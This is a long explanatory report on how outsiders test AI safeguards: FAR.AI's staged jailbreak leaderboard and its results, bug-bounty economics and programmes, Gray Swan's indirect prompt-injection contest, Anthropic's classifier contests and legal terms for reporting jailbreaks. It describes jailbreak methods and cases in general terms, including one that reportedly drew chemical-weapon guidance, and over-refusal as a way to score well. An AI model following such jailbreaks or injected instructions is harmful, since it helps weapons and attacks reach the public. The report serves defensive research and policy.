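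In the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks into 1,500 attacks. They adapted most of the building blocks from published research, code repositories and online forums. They assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

They then wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were more general but plainly harmful. Trying every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers narrowed the attacks down in three stages:

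1. Each attack faced eight requests in each domain and had to succeed on at least half of them.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in the domain, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

Three automated judges scored each answer on whether it gave real help, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information. The main comparison covered the latest flagship models from four companies.

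| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

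Breaking Grok for cyberattacks alone cost an estimated $24. Expertise helped a lot, since 77% of the attacks the red-teamer had chosen were universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every attack.

The dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but they aren't market prices, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because even with no successes in 1,000 random attempts, about 3 attacks in every 1,000 could still work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models. On 3 August, five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

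FAR.AI's counts are probably too low. Its staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. They can't be spread that evenly, because FAR.AI still counted ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the judges may have missed some for Grok 4.5, so FAR.AI's count of zero is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

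The judges also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this but cite research suggesting that more capable models lose little of their ability when someone jailbreaks them.

### The Minimal Standard and the developers' replies

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art defences so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types the standard covers can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. These might include a filter on each request, a monitor on the model's reasoning and another filter on the answer, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

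Developers have already publicly described all the necessary defences, and more than one uses them in its products. A company that fails the standard therefore can't plausibly blame the limits of the technology. Passing shows much less, because the standard omits adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Shah added that Google tests extensively and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

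Shah is right that FAR.AI's totals treat every universal jailbreak alike. But each one worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous field, so Google can't reasonably dismiss all 249 found in Gemini as minor. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, asked why some companies use defences that evidently work and others don't, and cost may be part of the answer.

FAR.AI has a possible conflict of interest too. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. Even if none of them paid for this work, FAR.AI, like METR, depends on their goodwill for early access to future models. Developers that work closely with FAR.AI may also have had more chances to fix the kinds of weaknesses it looks for. Anyone who publishes a ranking should state beside each model whether they have worked for its developer, and on what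 terms.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, including outside testing and bug bounties. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

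Google DeepMind received the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI on risk assessment, the part of the index that covers testing. Yet its Gemini model did far worse than theirs on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A company can run a wide range of evaluations and still release a model with weak safeguards, so a buyer who wants to know how easily criminals could misuse a model shouldn't rely on the company's overall grade.

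The index also suggests that embarrassment has limited power. The best grade was a C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now say whether they pause would depend on what competitors do. These companies were evidently more worried about falling behind a rival than about a panel's criticism.

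### Robust safeguards, or preparation for the ranking?

The first edition of FAR.AI's leaderboard probably rewarded real robustness. Anthropic introduced layered defences in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, about a year before the leaderboard existed. Later editions will be harder to interpret, because every developer can now read which attacks the standard covers and train its next model on them.

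Some preparation of this kind would be welcome. If a developer blocks every jailbreak that people can assemble from public forums, its model will be less useful to careless criminals, whatever the developer's motive. But the developer might block only the jailbreaks that FAR.AI is likely to try, and then advertise its rank as proof of security.

Rankers can make such narrow preparation less rewarding by keeping some of their tests secret. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a rival public record of safety tests, keeps its test questions private. Rankers can also change their attacks. F5, a company that sells security products, publishes the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. In one update, the score of one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 91.03 to 73.31. Anyone can download that model and keep the same copy, so the fall probably reflects a change in the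 test. A ranker could also publish separate scores for old and new attacks. If a model did well only on the old ones, its rank would probably be due to preparation.

A model can also improve its rank by refusing too much. One that refused every question about chemistry would be hard to jailbreak on that subject but useless to a chemistry student. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common jailbreaks. Measuring both refusals and helpfulness is valuable, though developers can prepare more easily for the public evaluations.

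Rankings can also disagree. F5 placed GPT-5.5 low on its leaderboard, with a score of 65.35, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is, a company can quote only its most favourable ranking.

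Some evidence suggests that publicity and private warnings change what developers do, but the improvement may not last. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that after FAR.AI disclosed its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, later versions of their models made far fewer attempts, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that when newer models were tested in February, GPT and Claude had almost stopped complying on extreme topics, but Gemini had become worse. The companies might have made the earlier improvements anyway, and Google's apparently did not carry over to its next model. A ranking needs to cover every major release, because a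 company that has responded to criticism once may not keep doing so.

### Sharing the cost of a red team

Developers could also share the cost of testing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) suggested, as an experiment, forming a community of red-teamers from different organisations to focus on one reasonably well-defined part of AI. Members would see weaknesses across the industry, and smaller companies could use a better team than they could afford alone. The report's formal recommendation was only that developers run red-team exercises and share their methods and tools.

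Suppose four developers have similar models, and each faces the same figures as in the first example, with no liability. If one $2 million exercise could find a flaw common to all four models, the developers could split the bill equally, and each would pay $500,000 to save an expected $1.2 million. Each would then have a financial reason to test without any change in the law. This works only for shared weaknesses, and testers would still have to spend some time on each model. The biggest savings would come from work that developers would otherwise duplicate, such as writing harmful test requests and having experts check them.

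A developer might refuse to contribute and hope to learn the results anyway. In the example, it would gain the full $1.2 million by letting the other three pay. The team could give its detailed findings only to members, but that would leave other developers' users exposed to a flaw the team already knew about. Requiring every large developer to contribute would be better, perhaps through the same kind of levy that could fund outside evaluators.

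The 2020 report identified two practical obstacles: deciding what the team should cover and protecting companies' secrets. These are worst in fiercely competitive industries such as self-driving cars, where companies have a lot to gain from pooling their knowledge and a lot to lose if a rival sees it. Cooperation between competitors can also break competition law. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an independent third party could do the red-teaming to address this concern. It also pointed out that no company wants to be the first to reveal its failures if its competitors may stay silent. A third party could collect such reports anonymously, so that no contributor is singled out.

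FAR.AI already does something similar, testing several companies' models with one toolkit, though it publishes the results under each company's name. Brundage and colleagues warned that developers who share a red team may all miss the same flaws and feel safer than they are, and FAR.AI's leaderboard has the same weakness. So developers should share the routine work and spend some of the savings on testers who use different methods.

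## Do bounties and public contests find what staff miss?

A company can also offer money to people who find flaws, and so reach testers it would never have thought to hire. A bug bounty keeps that offer open for months or years, while a contest usually lasts days or weeks. Both can attract people with unusual skills, but the company has less control over where they look and how hard they try than it does with its own red team.

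### How a bounty works

Suppose the furniture shop opens a bounty on its assistant. It publishes a scope, which lists what security researchers may attack and which flaws the shop will pay for. For example, they may try to get a test copy of the assistant to refund invented orders, but may not touch real customers' accounts. A researcher who finds a flaw sends a report with the steps to reproduce it. Somebody at the shop then triages the report by reproducing the flaw, checking whether anyone has already reported it and deciding how serious it is. If the report is valid and new, the shop pays. Many companies run their bounties through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle the reports and payments.

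In a bounty programme, the researcher bears most of the risk. If a valid report pays £2,000, a search takes 40 hours and one search in five succeeds, the researcher earns an average of £10 an hour, and most searches earn nothing. The organisation running the bounty doesn't pay for the four failed searches, but it doesn't learn from them either, because researchers have no reason to report what didn't work.

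A researcher may also have other buyers for a flaw. The shop's flaw produced a refund in 3% of attempts, so at £200 a refund, 1,000 attempts would bring a fraudster about £6,000, three times the bounty. Most researchers wouldn't sell to a fraudster, but some people would. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research showing that underground markets pay about as much as legitimate bounties, or more, for ways to exploit software.

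### What a flaw is worth to the company

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a bounty as a race. The company sets its release date and its bounties, then expert researchers and criminals decide how hard to search for a severe flaw. Only the first to find it is rewarded, with the bounty and some recognition for a researcher, or whatever the flaw is worth to exploit for a criminal. Searching harder improves anyone's chances, but each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

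If both sides have equally large rewards relative to their costs, everyone is equally likely to win. With 20 researchers and five criminals, a researcher would get there first 80% of the time. A higher bounty makes the researchers search harder and raises that share. The company's most profitable bounty for a severe flaw is

*B* = ½(*L* + *gW* − *R*) − ½*D*

Here *L* is the company's loss if a criminal wins, *W* is the criminal's gain, and *R* is the value of recognition to the researcher. The factor *g* is the researchers' cost of effort divided by the criminals', so the bounty must rise if new tools make searching easier for criminals alone. The last term, *D*, equals *c*(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1)/(*mK*), where *n* is the number of researchers, *m* the number of criminals, *c* the researchers' cost of effort and *K* the probability that a severe flaw remains at release. The bounty therefore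 falls as more researchers join and rises if a severe flaw is more likely to remain.

In a model by Gal-Or and colleagues, the best bounty rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of loss and falls by 50 cents for each dollar's worth of recognition. They prove that a company in the model makes more profit with a bounty whenever the conditions for a paid programme hold. The company trades part of its risk of a very large loss for smaller payments that it owes only when somebody finds something.

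This argument for bounties works well for ordinary software but less well for AI models, because the formula counts only the company's own loss. In the earlier example of a flaw that would cost other people $20 million, a developer that ignored the harm to others would offer $10 million less than one that had to pay for all of it. Nobody offers bounties that large, so the formula is more useful for judging whether a bounty should go up or down than for setting the amount. It also implies that a programme should pay more if it makes researchers sign an NDA, because they get less recognition for work they can't show anyone.

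The model also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, because the company then repairs the flaw. But a developer that pays for a jailbreak may not be able to remove the underlying weakness, so someone else can find a variant. OpenAI excluded such problems from its first bounty programme for a similar reason. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

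A bounty might lead a company to do less of its own testing. In the basic model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a company with a bounty releases its product earlier because each extra week of internal testing is worth less to it. They warn managers not to treat a bounty as a substitute for internal testing, and say the result depends on whether the company can process reports and deliver repairs quickly. If the product is an AI model that could help someone make a weapon, an earlier release would also put people at risk who have no share in the extra profit.

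### What developers pay in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some jailbreaks, but they keep those programmes separate from their bounties for software flaws.

OpenAI raised its rates for software flaws in early November. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for high-quality reports and regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI had already raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The bigger change in November was to the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average. This should matter more to most researchers than a maximum that few will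 receive.

OpenAI also announced a security sprint, in which outside specialists will join its teams to attack its systems. Researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. Unlike a bounty, a sprint lets OpenAI direct outside specialists to systems that bounty hunters have ignored.

The highest published payments for jailbreaks are for biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary programme into a permanent private one and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The original task, set out in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was to find a single prompt that got answers to all five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would receive the full reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that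 produces detailed biological information, and gives participants free access to a version of its latest model for testing. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest payment | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Ordinary software flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
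| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and abuse of accounts | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Selected applicants, under NDA |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | Selected applicants, under NDA |

OpenAI pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, but less than for an exceptional flaw. It pays far less for a way to hijack an agent. Quinn reported that the safety programme, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March, pays at most $7,500. This programme excludes jailbreaks and accepts a hijacking attack only if it works at least half the time.

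That threshold makes triage easier, since staff can confirm a report in a few attempts. But it excludes some attacks that would be very useful to a criminal. If 1,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 10% of the time, the attack will succeed against about 100 of them. A programme could accept less reliable attacks if the researcher supplied logs of enough attempts to show the success rate.

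Private programmes also have some theoretical support. Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that a company should invite fewer experts than the number of criminals it expects, but should invite more as that number rises. When more experts compete, each is less likely to win and so less willing to work hard. However, they calculate what maximises the company's profit, and they assume the company can tell who the experts are.

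### When reports cost almost nothing to write

Language models have made it easy to produce a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. A person might generate one in a minute, and an engineer might need an hour to disprove it. Bugcrowd said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub had split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one.

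Platforms have responded by making it harder to take part. One limits new researchers to a single report a day until they have earned a payment, and another takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. Oyama and colleagues added these barriers and the cost of triage to the model by Gal-Or and colleagues. The barriers reduce the number of bad reports, but they also drive away good researchers and do nothing to stop criminals, who never use the platform. In one set of calculations, higher barriers cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9.

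The company gains from the barriers only if triaging reports costs enough for the savings to exceed the extra losses to criminals. The break-even cost is higher for companies that would lose more in a breach, so strict rules are more likely to leave them worse off. These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In these calculations, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the barriers, because it could already discourage reports by paying less.

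Strict proof requirements have already hurt good researchers. GitGuardian, a security company, reported some leaked private keys and received no bounty because the reviewers wanted proof that it could have obtained only by carrying out a real attack. OpenAI's bonus for a reliable demonstration seems a better approach, since it rewards good reports without charging anyone to submit one. It won't stop bad reports, so a company that pays such bonuses still needs enough staff to read every submission.

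### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company, runs the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that contestants could jailbreak models from every company when the Arena opened in September 2024. He said open models from Chinese laboratories often failed within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

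The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, someone a developer probably would not have recruited for a red team. About 15,000 people joined the Arena's online community.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the platform with its largest contest so far, offering $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection. Contestants planted instructions for AI agents in places such as web pages and forum posts. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan built simulated environments for the attacks, had outside testers check whether an agent could escape them, and monitored the agents during the contest. It also required a person to supervise each agent and barred anyone who ignored an agent's misbehavior. After the Hugging Face breach, these precautions are important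 in any contest involving agents.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The new Arena therefore includes exercises for beginners, training certificates and, for the best performers, a route into paid or professional testing. That could ease the shortage of outside evaluators, even if a contest finds nothing new.

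A contest can produce far more attempts than a small team could make by hand. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, hundreds of participants averaged nearly 600 attempts each. But many attempts don't necessarily mean much variety, because contestants competing for points have good reason to repeat whatever worked last time.

### Three exercises open to the public

Governments have tried a different kind of event, meant to bring in ordinary people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* compares three exercises from late 2024 that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped organise.

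The first exercise ran in September and October as part of Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a pilot run by NIST, the US standards agency. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They competed online to make three language models fail in three settings, seeking harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

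The organisers then selected testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference, from 24 to 26 October. Four model owners had submitted office software that used AI. The testers worked in two teams and looked for failures in six categories of risk drawn from NIST's guidance. They also assessed whether those categories were useful to a red team, which the people who write such guidance can't easily judge themselves.

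Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held the third exercise with Humane Intelligence, partly online and partly in person. Participants from nine countries tested models for cultural bias in nine languages. A model can avoid an insulting stereotype in English but repeat it in another language, and a developer may have no one on staff who would notice. The organisers said the results provided useful data for new benchmarks and showed the Singaporean government where to investigate further.

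The comparison describes enrolment and design in some detail, but does not report how many attacks succeeded or how many of the failures were new to the developers. It is therefore good evidence that a government can recruit a varied group of testers, but weaker evidence that such a group finds what staff miss. The stakes also differed greatly between settings, from annoying spoilers to bad food allergy advice that could kill someone.

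### What a crowd can't do

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that public red-teaming events give people too little influence, and ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They interviewed 26 people and observed three events for Data & Society, an American research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They say such events let the public test only systems that companies have already built. Someone who tests a meal planner can show that it gives bad advice, but has no say in whether a clinic should use it or what the company should have tested earlier.

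They also object that participants in most events only write prompts. Red teams in the armed forces and computer security also examine organisations, because accidents often result from routine decisions that nobody questioned. People writing prompts would not have discovered that OpenAI was failing to act on its own staff's warning in spring 2026.

Singh and colleagues think that prompting has value and that public events teach people how AI models fail. Their criticism is strongest when a company presents such an event as public oversight. If participants can't choose the questions and the company doesn't have to respond to their findings, they do useful work for the company without gaining any control over it. An organiser could improve this by letting the people most likely to be affected choose some of the tests, and by requiring the company to respond publicly to the results.

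Crowds also usually lack access to unreleased models, and Gray Swan's public contests use only models with their safeguards on. Developers sometimes give selected outsiders more access. Gray Swan runs private contests, sometimes without safeguards, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack filters that the company had not yet released.

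Few members of the public know enough to judge a model's most dangerous answers. A lawyer who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, can't tell whether the explanation is correct. Anthropic therefore gives participants a fixed set of harmful questions and grades the answers itself, so participants only need to be good at getting past safeguards. They may find new routes to dangers the company's staff already had in mind, but they are unlikely to discover a danger the staff overlooked.

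Coverage also suffers when one scenario is easy and another looks hopeless, because most contestants will choose the easy one and the organiser will learn very little about the other. It would help to pay some participants for documented work on neglected scenarios, whether or not they succeed.

### How to read a contest that nobody wins

Anthropic held two contests to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what a user writes and what the model answers, and only the second was won. In the first, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. The reward was up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

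Anthropic then improved the system, because the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the new version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

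The public found something that Anthropic's own tests had missed. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and Anthropic paid the four winners a combined $55,000. That works out to about $15 per hour of participants' work, less than most professional red teams cost.

The two results are not directly comparable. The later version refused fewer requests, and participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would struggle to find this out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

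But even if universal jailbreaks had been equally hard to find in both contests, the difference in results would not be surprising. At a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour contest would find none about 44% of the time. Finding none in 3,000 hours is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks, which a criminal group or a hostile state could easily do.

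This calculation treats every hour as equally useful, but skill probably matters more than hours. If only one person in 100 were skilled enough to break a particular safeguard, a random group of 183 people would have a 16% chance of including no such person, however long they tried. Participants in the first contest also averaged only about 16 hours each, while a difficult attack may take one expert several weeks.

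Skilled people may also decide not to take part, or find a jailbreak and not report it, because the reward is too small, the NDA is too strict, or another buyer offers more. Organisers can't count these people, and a larger prize reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A developer that defines winning narrowly can truthfully announce that nobody won, even if contestants obtained answers that most people would consider dangerous. In Anthropic's public contest, two of the four people who got all eight answers did not meet its definition of a universal jailbreak. A dispute over what counts as a bypass also followed the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The security writer Bruce Schneier's blog said that people had bypassed the model's restrictions on cyberattacks within days (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026)). Anthropic replied that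 the demonstration had not bypassed the model's safety classifiers (Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

An organiser who reports no winners should publish the definition of success, the reward, the hours worked and the participants' experience. Giving the same people an older or weaker version of the model to attack would help even more. If they break that version in an afternoon and then fail against the new one for a month, the new safeguards are probably what stopped them. If they can't break either version, the contest may have attracted the wrong people.

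## What legal terms let outside researchers report a flaw?

Suppose an independent researcher, outside any contest, finds a universal jailbreak that makes a model give detailed help with biological weapons, and the same method works on two rival companies' models. The researcher wants all three companies to fix the flaw and hopes to describe the work publicly once they have. They also want assurance that nobody will sue them or close their accounts for it. Few developers' terms allow all of this, and some developers offer little more than an email address.

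### The risks of looking for a flaw

A researcher with a flaw to report has probably already broken a contract, because probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that many terms forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. For example, a researcher who uses a script to run a jailbreak 500 times might count as collecting data automatically, but a report is much less useful if it doesn't measure how often the attack works.

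A developer can close a researcher's account without going to court. Its monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, since both send the same messages. A ban ends the research and prevents the researcher from checking whether a fix works. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty get a test version they can use safely, but everyone else has to risk an ordinary account.

Hacking law is probably a smaller danger. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers both people who break in and people who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law by misusing a database he was entitled to search. A researcher who only sends messages from their own account is in a similar position, although the Court left open whether limits written into a contract could count as limits on access. The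 danger grows after a ban, when a researcher who opens a new account may be acting without authorisation. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company had done so when it kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue. The policy applies to security flaws, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's advice on growing a pathogen would count as one.

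Copyright law raises a similar problem. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, with an exemption for good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another exemption to cover studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' own terms and account controls. That is mildly reassuring about copyright, but researchers still depend on what the companies allow.

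### Where a jailbreak report can go

Most AI companies' bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's main bounty, under its policy of 7 May 2026, covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks instead. OpenAI's public safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks, and invites researchers to apply to its private campaigns. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take a discrete step to fix them. A universal jailbreak in biology would easily meet the first condition, but there might be no discrete step that fixes it.

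Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team to report a universal jailbreak, enclosing redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report, but Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing.

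Researchers who report a flaw can expect less from a company if they have no personal contacts there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. Even when Gleave's FAR.AI reports a flaw, the companies decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a particular finding.

They also write that a person outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with weapons. This is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for universal jailbreaks in biology that people could use without applying to join a programme. But the page included no promise of a reply, legal protection or any right to publish, so the form didn't make reporting safe.

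The table compares the main routes. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and those on OpenAI's NDA and Anthropic's cyber programme, are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account.

| Route | Jailbreaks accepted | From whom | Pay | NDA | Right to publish or tell rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal, in biology | Accepted applicants | Yes | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
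| Anthropic, public form | Universal, in biology | Anyone | None offered | None mentioned | No terms given |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Those that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks | Anyone | No | No | Both, if the researcher agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, email | Any | Anyone | None offered | None mentioned | No terms given |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal, in biology | Accepted applicants | Yes | Yes | The NDA covers all findings; no clear right to tell rivals |
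| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None | – | – | – | – |
| Google, feedback inside its products | Single answers, with no way to describe the method | Any user | No | None mentioned | No terms given |
| SpaceXAI, email | Any | Anyone | None offered | None mentioned | No terms given |
| Meta | None | – | – | – | – |

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, which let users mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. Google doesn't guarantee that it will act on this feedback. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

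Google's argument may justify not paying for every jailbreak, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse reports. If a repair will take a year, Google needs to hear about the flaw as early as possible so it can add a filter or watch for people using the attack in the meantime.

### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Terms can differ greatly even within one company. Under the NDA for Anthropic's biology bounty, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the safeguards or who else is taking part. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish everything they submit.

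Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, which opened on HackerOne in the summer of 2026, has almost opposite terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing. But the programme doesn't pay. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels could tempt people to sell jailbreaks on the black market. That is a good argument for paying in this programme too.

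Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference is due to outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. A cyber jailbreak had reportedly prompted the US government to take Fable 5 off the market in June, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it handled reports of such jailbreaks well.

There may also be a safety reason, since defenders can often stop a cyberattack by patching the software it targets, but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon once they are public. That would justify more secrecy about prompts and answers in biology, and a longer wait before publication. It wouldn't justify forbidding researchers to say, even in general terms, that they had found a jailbreak Anthropic has since fixed, or keeping the flaw from a rival developer whose model would give the same instructions.

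Neither programme suits the researcher with the biology jailbreak, because the open one doesn't accept it and the closed one could stop them from warning the other two companies. Writing to those companies before signing the NDA might avoid the problem, but the researcher would need a lawyer to be sure.

### Should researchers have to sign an NDA?

Developers have good reasons to want some secrecy. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak before the developer fixes the flaw, criminals can copy it. The test questions in a biology bounty also need protection, as do those in the government's classified tests.

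Computer security has dealt with the same problem for decades through coordinated disclosure. The researcher first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes only after an agreed period, called an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the embargo traditionally lasted a few months, and the researcher could still privately warn others affected during that time. They cite legal scholars who found that NDAs in ordinary bug bounties are now eroding this practice. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

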